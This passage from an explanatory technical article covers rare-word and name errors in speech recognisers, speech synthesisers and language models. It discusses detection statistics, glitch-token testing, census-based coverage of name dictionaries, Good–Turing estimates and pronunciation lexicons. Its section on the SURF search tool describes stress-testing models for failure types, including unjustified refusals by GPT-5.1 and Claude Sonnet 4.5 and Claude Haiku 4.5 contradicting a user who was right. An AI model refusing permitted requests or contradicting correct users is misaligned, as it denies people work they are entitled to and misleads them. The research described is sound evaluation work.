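Another approach is to run two models on the same input and flag where their outputs differ. In the lecture on animal behaviour, this would have caught the error on "Seitz", which Whisper and Canary misspelled in different ways, but not the error on "Lorenz", which both transcribed as "Lawrence". Models trained on similar text tend to predict the same common words, so they can make the same mistakes.

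Borodin and colleagues roughly estimate how often a second opinion helps. When one recogniser missed a word in a human recording, at least one of two others got it right 54% of the time. In the remaining cases all three were wrong, though the word would still have been flagged if their misspellings differed. *Pisets* points out that a second model, unlike a confidence score, also suggests an alternative word.

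Agreement between models can expose errors in the reference answers. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) used a panel of four speech recognisers to look for mistakes in the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli, a collection of parliamentary speeches. Human annotators had made 93% of the corrections that the panel proposed. The corrections affected about 3% of all words, as large a share as a good recogniser's total error rate on an easy test.

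### Why most flags can be false

The usefulness of these detectors depends on how common errors are. Suppose a synthesiser mispronounces 200 names on a list of 10,000. A detector that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct names will flag 160 mispronounced names and 490 correct ones. Only about 25% of the 650 flagged names are mispronounced, and the detector misses the other 40 errors.

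In general, if a share $r$ of names is wrong, and the detector flags a share $s$ of the wrong names and a share $f$ of the correct ones, then

$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)f}.$$

When errors are rare, false alarms matter more than missed errors. If a detector caught all 200 errors but flagged 5% of correct names, only 29% of its flags would be real errors. Cutting false alarms to 1% while catching 80% of errors would raise that share to 62%. The trained detector that Peng and colleagues built for clear audio caught 70.26% of wrong tokens and flagged 1.78% of correct ones on recordings of financial calls. At those rates, about 45% of the flags on the list of names would be real errors.

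Combining methods can help too. Suppose 1,000 of the names are missing from the lexicon and 150 of the 200 errors are among them. Applied only to those names, the original detector would find 120 errors and raise about 43 false alarms. 74% of its flags would then be correct, but it would find 40 fewer errors than if applied to all the names.

Whether 25% is acceptable depends on how the flags are used. An engineer who spends ten seconds listening to each name can check the 650 flagged names in under two hours, while the whole list would take 28 hours. A telephone assistant that asked callers to repeat every flagged name would annoy 490 of them unnecessarily.

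### Scoring rare words separately

If a developer already has a test set with correct answers, the simplest way to find failures on rare words is to score those words separately. This can change how systems rank. When Shmyrev excluded the 30,000 most frequent words, Qwen3-ASR substituted wrong words for more of the rare ones than Cohere's recogniser did, although its overall word error rate was lower (3.02% against 4.22%). Separate scores can also show progress that is hard to see in an average. A new version of Vosk, Shmyrev's own Russian recogniser, reduced the average error only from 9.74% to 9.53%, but the error on rare words fell from 28.39% to 25.7%.

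A frequency cut-off is easy to automate, but it misses names made of common words, such as the company name Notion. Shmyrev's measure also does not count omissions, so a recogniser that left rare words out would score better than one that misspelled them.

Wei and Zhao instead marked the important phrases, with a coding agent proposing them and people reviewing the results. If phrase $k$ occurs $N_k$ times in the correct transcript and $C_k$ times in the recogniser's output, the keyword error rate is

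$$\text{KER} = \frac{\sum_k |N_k - C_k|}{\sum_k N_k}.$$

The whole phrase has to match, so "Cloud Code" gets no credit for the correct "Code". Omissions count as errors. But the formula ignores position, so if a recogniser misses a name in one place and wrongly inserts it elsewhere in the same clip, the two errors cancel out.

The same split is also informative outside speech. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested language models on entity linking, which means matching a name in a text to the right entry in a database. The error rate was 31.1% on rare entities and 8.4% on common ones. On rare entities, a smaller share of errors came from confusing one plausible candidate with another, and a larger share of answers were completely wrong.

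Because rare words seldom appear, a test needs a lot of material to measure error rates on them precisely. With 183 name words, a measured error rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 15%. A public test set may also contain few of the names that a particular business needs. Brown advises building a test set from the setting where the system will be used, with its customers' names, local places and products.

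### Round-trip checks

Developers often test speech synthesis by synthesising a sentence, transcribing the audio with a speech recogniser and comparing the transcript with the original text. This method needs no human listeners and is quick enough to run on thousands of sentences, but it counts the recogniser's errors as the synthesiser's.

Borodin and colleagues measured this effect by giving the recogniser human recordings of the same sentences. In the audiobook recordings, it missed 1.5% of common words and 32.9% of very rare ones. In a second collection, with more names and numbers, it missed 66.7% of very rare words. The round-trip test would count these misses as errors by the human readers.

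They then checked two synthesisers, F5-TTS and Kokoro, more carefully. They set aside words that none of three recognisers got right in the human recording, and counted an error only if all three missed the word in every synthetic version. Most of the apparent errors on very rare words disappeared:

| Method of checking | F5-TTS | Kokoro |
|---|---|---|
| One recogniser, all very rare words | 21.8% | 25.0% |
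| One recogniser, only words that some recogniser got right in human speech | 10.1% | 13.4% |
| Three recognisers, same words | 3.4% | 4.7% |

In one typical case, a recogniser wrote "tess" for "Tessa" in the synthetic speech, while the other two wrote the name correctly. "Phoebe" remained an error because every transcript had it as "fuby" or "pube". About half of the remaining errors may be spelling variants, such as "Bessie" for "Bessy". Only a listener could tell whether they are, and Borodin and colleagues had not yet run a listening test.

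Ignoring any word that the recogniser misses in human speech discards the words more likely to contain synthesis errors. The other two recognisers found such errors on 3.9–6.0% of the ignored words, compared with 0.2–0.3% of the rest. Words that are hard to recognise are often hard for synthesisers to pronounce, presumably because both kinds of system were trained on too few examples of them.

The opposite fault is harder to notice. A recogniser may transcribe incorrect speech as the correct text because that text is more likely. *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors* (Luo and Wan, 2026) gives the example of a snooker score, "13-11", in a Chinese news report. Chinese has different words for the "to" in a score and the "to" in a range. The synthesiser used the word for a range, but the recogniser still transcribed it as a score.

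Luo and Wan listened to 110 passages chosen for their high risk of such misreadings. The synthesiser misread 55 of them, and for 46 of these at least one recogniser wrote the correct text. The proportion would be different in ordinary news, but it shows how often the test can fail on the material where it is needed. When Luo and Wan cut out the misread words and transcribed them on their own, 18 of the 46 errors became visible.

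Recognisers that rely less on context are better at exposing wrong speech. Across 97 recordings with hidden errors from two synthesisers, Qwen3-ASR, which is built on a language model, missed the error and wrote the correct text for 40, while the older design Paraformer did so for only 2. Relying less on context does not prevent false alarms, though. One recogniser that Borodin and colleagues used had no language model and still missed 30.3% of very rare words in the human audiobook recordings.

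Automatic transcription checks may be too strict on names more often than they are too lenient. Kurihara and colleagues compared listeners' majority verdicts with Whisper's transcripts on about 150 names, and the two disagreed on eight. In seven of those, the transcript did not confirm a name that the listeners had accepted.

### Testing every token

A language model's vocabulary is finite, so a developer can test all of it. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on every token in their vocabularies. For each token, the model had to repeat the string exactly, spell it character by character, and count its characters. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. A vocabulary of 248,320 tokens requires about 745,000 short prompts, which is manageable for an automated test.

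The share of glitch tokens ranged from 11.9% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% in Mistral-7B. Part of this reflects the counting test. Language models process tokens rather than letters, so they can miscount the characters of a string that they otherwise handle well. Between 15% and 29% of the flagged tokens failed only the counting test. The counts that Tang and colleagues give for stricter definitions imply these rates:

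| Model | Fails any of the three tests | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.9% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2% | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.5% | 13.8% | 9.6% |

Without the counting test, the range across all ten models falls to 9.5–13.8%. The repetition test most closely matches the failure that made " SolidGoldMagikarp" famous, and that test alone gives a range of 6.8–9.6%.

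Many of these tokens are fragments that users rarely type. "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B because the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" out of it, and the longer token replaces it in nearly every text. Others do appear in practice. Given "fortawesome", a string associated with an icon library, one model described a game about building forts, but it answered correctly when the user put a space after "fort".

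To check whether the tests predict failures in real tasks, Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models. They asked the models to answer questions about names containing the tokens, copy text containing them and complete code identifiers. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. This suggests the tests are useful, though they also label a fair number of tokens as glitches that cause no trouble in ordinary use.

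Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) uses the model's weights to find tokens likely to cause failures, instead of prompting the model with every token. Training pushes the output vectors of all tokens absent from the training data in roughly the same direction, so they end up similar. The method starts with known unused tokens, looks for others with similar vectors, and checks these candidates by asking the model to repeat them. For some models, it looks for unusually small input vectors instead. This requires far fewer prompts than testing the whole vocabulary and gives some evidence about the cause of the failures. But it needs access to the weights, and it can miss well-trained tokens that fail for another reason, which prompting every token would find but not explain.

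### Searching for kinds of prompt that fail

Testing every possible prompt in this way is feasible for some very small models but not for large ones. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches for kinds of prompt instead of individual strings. They were interested in failures such as Claude Haiku 4.5's reply when asked whether 5+8=13, which was that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 13. Nothing in the question is rare, but the model had presumably learned to associate the form of the question with contradicting the user.

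The search program, called SURF, begins with a written description of the failure to look for, such as contradicting a user who is right. It also has a large collection of prompt attributes, for example "the query is in Russian". In each round it picks up to five attributes at a time and has a language model write a prompt that fits them all. It sends about 360 such prompts to the model under test, and a judge, also a language model, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. SURF keeps the worst cases found so far and gives each attribute $a$ the weight

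$$w(a) = \sum_j s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j],$$

where $s_j$ is the score of case $j$ and $A_j$ the set of attributes behind it. Attributes that keep appearing in bad cases become more likely in the next round. A run usually settles within 5 to 15 rounds, and the team typically ran 15 searches in parallel because each one tends to end up with different kinds of prompt.

SURF found failures in every model the researchers tested, all from 2025 or earlier. When it searched for unjustified refusals, all 75 final cases were real failures for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 1% were for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how easily the search finds failures, not how often users encounter them. The failures did not depend on exact wording. When the researchers rephrased the top 45 prompts from each search 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version, the models typically still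 failed in tens of percent of cases.

A companion program, TURF, searches the training data for the cause. Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have published that data. A language model first describes ten features of every training prompt and ten of every training answer. Given a bad answer, TURF identifies the features that make it bad, finds the 1,000 most similar answer features in the training data, and counts which prompt features appear with them most often.

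For example, Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded prompts with code that the user hadn't asked for. TURF found that formal vocabulary accompanied 831 of the 1,000 closest matches. In the training data, 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" came from a single set of coding exercises, so the model had in effect learned to treat the word as a request to write a program.

Such a match is only a correlation, so the team tested another case by retraining. Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data included about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", each with an answer rejecting the premise. When the team removed such examples, or added similar questions about true inventions, the retrained models denied fewer true claims and still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

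Tracing is valuable because it identifies a group of inputs that are likely to fail together. Knowing about the 250 questions lets a developer predict what will happen with the telephone and the steam engine, rather than only patch the answer about the lightning rod. Tracing can be much simpler for rare names. Murray and colleagues note that a keyword search of the training data is sometimes enough when a failure involves a particular proper noun.

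SURF needs a description of the failure to start from, so it is unlikely to find kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Its attributes came from the prompts in one training set, which may include little about, say, Polish surnames. TURF needs the training data, which most companies keep private, and Murray and colleagues applied it only to the examples used for supervised fine-tuning, leaving out the later reinforcement learning.

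### Reports from users

Murray and colleagues observe that companies usually discover the full range of their models' failures only after release, when many different people start using them. User reports need no test set, and they concern inputs that somebody cares about. But a user has to notice the error, know the right answer and take the trouble to report it.

Complaints are less likely to reveal a failure on a rare name, even if people with rare names complain as readily as everyone else. Suppose 1% of customers whose name a system mispronounces report it. A surname shared by 10,000 customers produces about 100 reports. For a surname shared by 20 customers, the chance that nobody reports it is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. Five hundred such surnames would also affect 10,000 customers and produce about 100 reports, but these would be spread over roughly 90 names. In a list sorted by number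 of complaints, the common surname comes first and the rare ones look like isolated failures, even if they all fail for the same reason.

Some people never get the chance to complain about an error because they don't see it. If a speech recogniser misspells an absent colleague's name in the minutes of a meeting, for example, the colleague may never read them. Brown noticed that "I knew" should have been "Ainu" because he had dictated the article himself, but a later reader would have had to guess. Tassel, the graduation company, avoids much of this bias by asking every graduate instead of waiting for complaints.

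## How much of the input a growing list can cover

A developer fixing mispronounced names usually starts with the ones that users request most. If each dictionary entry corrects only its own name, as the entry for "Benigni" does, the list of entries covers a share of requests equal to the combined frequency of its names. How fast this coverage grows depends on how steeply frequency falls from common names to rare ones.

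The usual first approximation is Zipf's law, which the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf popularised with counts of words in texts. Under this law, frequency is proportional to 1/rank. The second most common name occurs half as often as the most common, and the hundredth occurs a hundredth as often. If there are $N$ names, the one at rank $r$ accounts for a share $p_r$ of all uses, and the top $k$ together cover $C(k)$:

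$$p_r = \frac{1}{r\,H(N)}, \qquad C(k) = \frac{H(k)}{H(N)}, \qquad H(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i}.$$

$H(n)$ is close to $\ln n + 0.577$, so making the list ten times longer adds only about $\ln 10$, or 2.3, to $H(k)$. With a million names in total, $H(N)$ is 14.39, so each tenfold increase in the list's length adds about 16 percentage points of coverage.

| Entries | $H(k)$ | Coverage | Uses of the last name added |
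|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 52% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.79 | 68% | 1 in 144,000 |
| 100,000 | 12.09 | 84% | 1 in 1.4 million |

If an entry takes five minutes to research and write, one person can finish the first 1,000 in about two working weeks, and these cover half of all uses. Reaching 84% would take that person about four years.

An entry only helps if the system would otherwise have got the name wrong. If the system mispronounces a share $e$ of the uses of unlisted names, the error rate with $k$ entries is $e\,(1 - C(k))$. With $e$ at 30%, the error rate falls to about 14% after 1,000 entries, 10% after 10,000 and 5% after 100,000. Skipping names the system already pronounces correctly avoids writing most of the entries, but someone still has to check those names.

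### Real surnames

The US census provides a good test of the formula. Word, Coleman and colleagues, in *Demographic Aspects of Surnames from Census 2000*, counted the surnames of nearly 270 million people. Their counts give the following coverage, next to what Zipf's law predicts for a million names:

| Most common surnames | Zipf's law | 2000 census |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 18% | 4.0% |
| 275 | 43% | 26.2% |
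| 3,287 | 60% | 55.0% |
| 23,656 | 74% | 76.6% |
| 151,671 | 87% | 89.8% |

The formula works well for lists of several thousand names or more but badly for the most common names. It predicts that 6.9% of the population has the most common surname, but only 0.9% has the surname Smith. Frequency also falls more slowly than 1/rank among the most common names. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring Surnames from the 2010 Census*, Johnson has 79% as many bearers as Smith and Williams has 67%, whereas Zipf's law predicts 50% and 33%.

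Because the top names cover so little, the middle of the list covers more than the formula predicts. Between 275 and about 24,000 names, each tenfold increase adds roughly 25 percentage points of coverage, instead of the predicted 16. The gains then shrink quickly. Going from 151,671 names to 1.15 million adds less than 8 points, and the last five million names cover 2.5% of people.

Some of the names in that long tail are not real surnames. About four million names, 65% of the total, had a single bearer. Word and colleagues think many of these were full names run together, and others were scanning errors or misspellings of common names. The number of genuine surnames must therefore be well below the 6.2 million they counted. But a telephone system that reads names from customer records will also encounter such errors, and no dictionary will list them.

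The five most common surnames in 2020 were the same as in 2010, Newsday reported. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) lists 156,621 surnames with 100 or more bearers, slightly more than the 151,671 in 2000.

Speech engineers who measured coverage for their own dictionaries got similar results. Vitale's *An Algorithm for High Accuracy Name Pronunciation by Parametric Speech Synthesizer* (1991), which describes a commercial system, cites a study of 75 million US households in which 175,000 names covered 88.7%, close to the 88% that Zipf's law predicts. In Britain, Fackrell and Skut's *Improving Pronunciation Dictionary Coverage of Names by Modelling Spelling Variation* reports that a dictionary of 23,746 surnames covered 75.2% of the entries in a postal database. Covering the rest would have taken more than five million more names.

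Coverage also depends on the place and the kind of name. Vitale cites a count in which 40,000 names covered 93% of the Kansas City telephone book. A list of that length covers far less nationally, presumably because one city has fewer different names. Vitale expected much lower figures for large cities on the coasts. It also takes fewer first names than surnames to cover most people. In the British data, the 1,000 most common first names covered over 90% of people, while the 1,000 most common surnames covered a little over 50%.

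Estimates that ignore the tail can be far too optimistic. Vitale repeats a 1985 claim by the speech researcher Murray Spiegel that a dictionary of the 5,000 most common names would bring the error rate below 2.5%, even if the system got a quarter of all other names wrong. That requires the 5,000 names to cover 90% of people. Interpolating between the census figures gives about 60%, which would leave an error rate of 10%. The figures in Spiegel's later Speech Technology article, *The Difficulties with Names*, don't support the claim either, since 2,000 names cover about half of Americans and 20% of Americans have a name outside the top 50,000.

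### The chance that the next name is new

To use Zipf's law, a developer has to guess how many names exist. The Good–Turing estimate avoids this and needs only a log of past requests. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If $n$ is the number of requests in the log and $N_1$ the number of names that occur in it exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next name is new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

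If a log of 10,000 requests contains 2,300 names that occur exactly once, about 23% of the next requests will be for names that are not in the log.

To see why this works, imagine taking one request out of the log and pretending that it has only just arrived. Its name would be new if it appears nowhere else in the log, which is true exactly when the name occurs once. Doing this for each of the 10,000 requests in turn gives 2,300 new names. The algebra is short as well. A name with probability $p_x$ occurs exactly once in $n$ requests with probability $n\,p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}$, so the expected number of such names is

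$$E[N_1] = \sum_x n\,p_x (1-p_x)^{n-1} = n \cdot P(\text{request } n \text{ is for a name not among the previous } n-1).$$

Dividing by $n$ gives the estimate. Strictly, it applies to a log one request shorter, which makes no practical difference here.

For 10,000 independent requests, the estimate is typically off by less than one percentage point. Estimates from small logs are much less reliable. The University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* includes a simulation that draws 100 numbers at random from 1 to 1,000. In five runs, the estimated chance of a new number ranged from 84% to 96%, while the true chance was always between 90% and 91%. The method suits names, since Ohannessian and Dahleh (2010) found that it performs particularly well when rare items make up much of the total, as they do in natural language.

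A figure of 23% would be low for surnames. The 2000 census counts imply that if a log held the surnames of 10,000 randomly chosen Americans, about half of the people added next would have a surname not yet in it. A real log with a figure of 23% would probably come from a service where the same people or places come up repeatedly.

An extension of the formula helps in deciding which entries to write. According to *How Much is Unseen Depends* (2024), the chance that the next name has occurred exactly $j$ times so far is about $(j+1)N_{j+1}/n$, where $N_{j+1}$ is the number of names that have occurred $j+1$ times. If 600 names in the log occurred exactly twice, the 2,300 names that occurred once will account for about $2 \times 600 / 10{,}000$, or 12%, of future requests, though they make up 23% of the log. An entry for one of them will be useful about once in 19,000 requests.

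The estimate is the chance that a name is missing from the log, not the chance that the system gets it wrong. If 23% of requests contain a new name and the system mispronounces 30% of new names, it will mispronounce a new name in about 7% of requests.

The derivation assumes that requests are independent and come from one fixed distribution. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) makes the same assumption. Real logs depart from it in several ways. For example, if one customer calls five times, the customer's name no longer counts as occurring once. The estimate may still be right for the next call, but it will be too low for the next new customer, so a company that expects to grow should count customers instead of calls.

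The census has the same problem, because relatives share surnames. Carolina Demography (2016) reports that 3.9 million surnames occurred once among the roughly 295 million people named in the 2010 data. By the Good–Turing formula, only 1.3% of additional people would have a surname not already recorded. The figure might be higher for an additional household, because the 3.9 million excludes anyone who lives with a relative of the same name. But every misspelling that occurs once adds to the 3.9 million, so the estimate could be too low or too high.

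A change in the population of users is more serious, because the old log contains no sign of it. Suppose the service with the 23% estimate opens in a new region that soon supplies a fifth of its requests, and 80% of those requests are for names not in the log. The true rate of new names is then $0.8 \times 23\% + 0.2 \times 80\%$, or about 34%, but the estimate from the old log is still 23%.

Such differences between populations are common. In most of the cities that Spiegel compared in Speech Technology, only 50–75% of the 20 most common surnames were also in the national top 20. First names also vary with age. In 2020 the most common first names in the US population were Michael, John, James, David and Robert, while The Washington Times (2026) lists Liam, Noah and Oliver as the leading names for newborn boys. A hospital's estimate from adult patients would therefore be a poor guide to the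 names of newborns. The U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026) shows that surnames change more slowly, but all except one of the fastest-growing surnames in the top 1,000 between 2010 and 2020 were predominantly Asian.

A simple safeguard is to measure what share of each week's requests are for names the service has never received. If that share is well above the estimate, the population has probably changed.

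### When one fix corrects several names

So far we have assumed that each entry corrects only one name. If each entry also corrects $m$ related names, $k$ entries correct up to $(m+1)k$ names, but the effect on coverage depends on how common the related names are in the input.

In the best case, the $m$ other names that each fix also corrects are the most common names still on the developer's list. Coverage is then $H((m+1)k)/H(N)$, so the gain is about $\ln(m+1)/H(N)$. With $m = 9$, each fix covers as many names as ten entries, which adds the usual 16 percentage points.

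Related names are more likely to be scattered through the whole list, including its long tail. If they are a random selection of the names without entries, and no two fixes correct the same one, coverage is

$$C(k) + (1 - C(k))\,\frac{mk}{N-k}.$$

For a million names, the two assumptions give very different results:

| Fixes | No transfer | $m = 9$, common related names | $m = 9$, random related names |
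|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.0% | 68.0% | 52.4% |
| 10,000 | 68.0% | 84.0% | 70.9% |

If 1,000 fixes also correct 9,000 random related names, those extra corrections raise coverage by only 0.4 points. The gain may be smaller in practice because fixes overlap. For example, if fixing "Benigni" also corrects every other Italian name with "gn", fixing "Mascagni" adds nothing.

Fackrell and Skut tried a cautious form of transfer. Their program compared names in the dictionary that sound alike, such as Linsey and Lynsey, and learned which spelling changes leave the pronunciation the same. It then looked for unlisted names that such a change would turn into a listed one, and copied the pronunciation. This added about 5,000 surnames to the 23,746, so $m$ was only about 0.2. Coverage rose by only one percentage point, from 75.2% to 76.2%, which represents about half a million people. This slightly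 overstates the benefit, because five listeners judged only about 81% of a sample of the surname matches to be correct. They accepted the match between "Whatkinson" and "Watkinson" but rejected the one between "Moli" and "Morley".

The value of $m$ can be much larger when names are made of reusable parts. In *Name pronunciation in German text-to-speech synthesis*, Jannedy and Möbius found that 295 strings of letters accounted for 2,969 of 3,837 German city names, or about ten names per string. They chose the strings from the same set of names, so each string would probably account for a smaller share of new names.

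They also built a system that assembles street names from such parts and tested it on 206 names from data they had not used to build it. It correctly pronounced 35 names that their general-purpose system got wrong, but mispronounced 15 that the general-purpose system got right. The parts help with new names, but new errors cancelled nearly half of the gain. Surnames such as Macioce don't divide into familiar words as German street names do, so a developer would have to look for shared spelling rules instead.

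### Who still hears their name mispronounced

Patching names in order of frequency is the quickest way to reduce the average error rate. Under Zipf's law, an entry for the 1,000th most common name prevents 100 times as many errors as an entry for the 100,000th, if the system would otherwise get both wrong. But the remaining errors then all affect people with uncommon names.

Suppose a system mispronounces 30% of Americans' surnames, with the same error rate for common and rare names. The developer then adds correct pronunciations for all 23,656 surnames that had at least 1,000 bearers in the 2000 census. The error rate falls to zero for the 77% of people whose names are on the list but stays at 30% for the other 63 million, which brings the overall rate down to 7%.

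The average also doesn't show whether mistakes are spread evenly across people. If the system always pronounces a name the same way, an error rate of 7% means that about one person in 14 hears a mistake on every call and everybody else hears none.

The assumption of equal error rates was generous, since systems tend to do worse on rare names. When Vitale tested a synthesiser without its dictionary, accuracy could fall by 30% or more on common names, and it fell further on names chosen at random. Spiegel's article in Speech Technology reports that the best systems of its time were over 99% accurate on common names and at least 92–94% accurate on very rare ones. Even those systems could therefore have an error rate several times as high on very rare names as on common ones.

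Any surname list of moderate length will miss many White Americans as well as members of ethnic minorities, because White Americans have the most varied surnames. The Washington Times reports how many surnames it took to cover a quarter of each group in the 2020 census: 35 for Hispanic Americans, 45 for Asian Americans, 50 for Black Americans, 160 for American Indians and 334 for White Americans.

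However, a list ordered by national frequency puts even the most typical names of a small group far down. In 2000, Zhang ranked only 963rd, with 33,202 bearers. Spelling also matters when a name is missing from the list. A converter that applies English spelling rules will probably get "Whatkinson" right without an entry, but it is much less likely to get "Xoumphayvient" right, which is one of Spiegel's examples of a surname that belongs to a single household. A growing list therefore serves people worst when their names are both rare and spelled according to another language's rules.

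These people also gain the most when a fix transfers to related names, although the average barely changes. In the example where 1,000 fixes each transferred to nine random related names, coverage rose by only 0.4 points. But that rise came from 9,000 different names, most of them so rare that a developer working down the list one entry at a time would probably never have reached them.

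## Fixes by lookup: dictionary entries, substitution tables and filters

A lookup fix compares a system's input or output with a list and, on a match, substitutes something a developer chose beforehand. Everything else passes through unchanged. This makes the effects easy to predict, but one extra letter can defeat the fix. The coverage figures for a growing list are calculated as if an entry works every time its name comes up, even when the text doesn't match the entry.

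### What a lexicon entry matches

Bagshaw and colleagues give the following entry for Benigni in the W3C format. The `grapheme` line holds the spelling, and the `phoneme` line holds the pronunciation in the International Phonetic Alphabet.

```xml
<lexeme>
  <grapheme>Benigni</grapheme>
  <phoneme>bɛˈniːnji</phoneme>
</lexeme>
```

If the text mentions "the Benignis", the engine finds no entry with that spelling and falls back on its grapheme-to-phoneme model, which pronounces the name with a hard g. If "Benignis" were added to the existing entry as a second spelling, the engine would match it but leave off the final "z" sound, because every pronunciation in an entry applies to every spelling in it. The plural therefore needs its own entry.

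The possessive "Benigni's" is less predictable. An engine that splits off the "'s" before the lookup will find the name and can add the ending itself, while one that treats the whole string as a word will not. Since the plural and the possessive sound the same, a cautious developer can cover both with one more entry:

```xml
<lexeme>
  <grapheme>Benignis</grapheme>
  <grapheme>Benigni's</grapheme>
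  <phoneme>bɛˈniːnjiz</phoneme>
</lexeme>
```

Capital letters and language settings can also prevent a match. Microsoft's custom lexicons are case-sensitive, so a company whose customer records are in capitals would have to list "BENIGNI" as well. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, applies a lexicon only if its language matches the one chosen for the speech. If several lexicons contain the same word, the first match applies, so an old entry can override a corrected one in a later lexicon. Some software ignores lexicons altogether. DAISY tells e-book producers, in undated guidance, that no reading system supports lexicons yet.

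A word with two readings, like "Koch", causes the opposite problem. An entry that corrects the pronunciation of "lead pipe" for a plumbing firm also applies to "lead the way". If the firm lists both pronunciations, a speech recogniser has to accept either, but a synthesiser has to pick one. Under the standard, it uses the first pronunciation marked as preferred, or the first in the file if none is marked, unless its makers have documented another way of choosing. The format lets a developer label an entry with a role, such as "past tense" for the reading of "read" that sounds like "red". But version 1.0 of the W3C's markup language for synthesis, current when the standard came out in 2008, could not select an entry by its role.

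A dictionary entry can even break a pronunciation that the engine previously got right. In Italian, "file" is both a loan word from English, pronounced the English way, and the plural of "fila" (queue). Bagshaw and colleagues show an entry for the loan word and note that it takes precedence over the engine's own pronunciation. If the engine had been using context to tell the two words apart, the entry would make it pronounce both the English way.

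Instead of writing phonetic symbols, developers can enter an alias, a respelling in ordinary letters. The standard describes this as a crude mechanism and gives the example of "tie land" for Thailand. An alias works only if the engine reads the respelling literally, and newer voices do not always do that. In *AI TTS and SSML functionality*, a forum thread about e-learning software, BrendtWaters reports that respelling "lead" as "led" worked with an older voice, but that the newer AI voice treated "led" as an acronym and read out the letters. This is one user's experience, but it is plausible, because a model that goes straight from text to speech interprets the respelling like any other text.

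### Regaining control without a dictionary stage

CosyVoice 3 is a speech synthesiser from the Chinese company Alibaba. Du and colleagues added phonetic symbols to its vocabulary, so a sentence can mix ordinary words with words written out as sounds. The symbols are the CMU dictionary's phonemes for English and pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters, for Chinese. A developer can write out the sounds of "Benigni" and leave the rest of the sentence as ordinary text. A conventional lexicon placed in front of the model could make the replacement automatically.

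The model first had to learn what the phoneme symbols mean. The team replaced some words in training sentences with their phonemes and added the altered sentences to the training data. They replaced only words with a single possible pronunciation. In another variant, they replaced all kinds of words and used an automatic converter to predict the phonemes, but its errors paired symbols with recordings that did not match them.

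Du and colleagues tested the variants on words with more than one reading. The version trained on single-pronunciation words corrected 15 of 15 errors in Chinese and 9 of 9 in English, while the version that relied on guesses corrected 9 of 13 and 8 of 11. The test is so small that a method that corrects 75% of errors would get nine out of nine about once in 13 attempts. The test also used ambiguous words rather than rare names.

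Still, the result suggests that the ability to follow phonemes transfers. In training, phonemes replaced only words with one pronunciation, but the model also followed them for words with several. One round of training seems to let developers control the pronunciation of any word, provided that somebody supplies the right sounds, though each correction fixes only one word. Without such corrections, the model still makes more errors on unusual text. After its final round of training, the smaller version of CosyVoice 3 had a word error rate of 3.7% on ordinary English sentences and 7.6% on a set with rare words, tongue twisters and technical terms.

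SpeechSplice, the November 2026 method that Kurihara and colleagues used to correct misread Japanese words, needs no extra training. It suits encoder–decoder synthesisers, in which an encoder network turns the text into a list of vectors and a decoder network uses that list to generate speech. To correct a word, the program encodes the sentence twice, once as written and once with the word in a spelling that the model reads correctly, such as kana, the Japanese characters that spell out sounds. It then replaces the word's vectors in the first list with those from the second and leaves the other words' vectors unchanged. The decoder generates speech from this edited list.

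In listening tests for each language, 20 native speakers heard the unaltered and the altered recording and decided which of them, if either, contained a given name. They chose the altered one in 99.4% of judgments in English, 98.6% in Japanese and 100% in Chinese. Other listeners rated both kinds of recording as almost equally natural, for example 3.56 and 3.52 out of 5 in English.

However, those tests replaced one name with another, so they show that the decoder follows the new vectors, not that the method corrects names the model gets wrong. The 50 Japanese sentences with genuine misreadings are better evidence, and listeners chose the altered recording in 493 of 500 judgments. But this figure overstates how well the method works on rare names, because the set's 12 place names and surnames were included only after an automatic check had confirmed that the correction worked. A benchmark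 of 160 difficult Japanese readings did not use that kind of selection. The synthesiser clearly misread 45 of them and splicing corrected all 45, but few of the items were names.

A developer who already has a correct respelling could also type it in directly. Kurihara and colleagues typed in respellings to produce two sets of reference recordings for the 160 items, one with the right reading and one with a wrong reading. An automatic check detected the expected reading in 317 of the 320 recordings, so it is unclear how much splicing improves on a plain respelling for this synthesiser in Japanese.

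English is harder because it has no equivalent of kana. The share of words that came close to the intended sounds was 1% without splicing and 2% with it, on 300 pairs of English sentences in which the same written word had two readings. In Japanese, the same strict measure rose from 20% to 38%. To correct "Benigni", a developer would need a respelling that the model reads properly, such as "Beneenyee", which may take trial and error to find.

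Splicing mostly fails on decoder-only synthesisers. In these, text and speech form a single sequence, and the speech draws on the text in every layer. If the program replaces a word's vectors just before the last layer, all the earlier layers have already used the original word. Kurihara and colleagues compared ten systems by how often the replacement brought the sounds closer to the target. It did so 42–65% of the time in the five encoder–decoder systems, but only 3–27% of the time in the five decoder-only ones (Qwen3-TTS, XTTS-v2, Llasa-3B, CSM-1B and Bark). The measure is strict. Even the system that did so well with listeners scored only 52–57%, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the percentages themselves.

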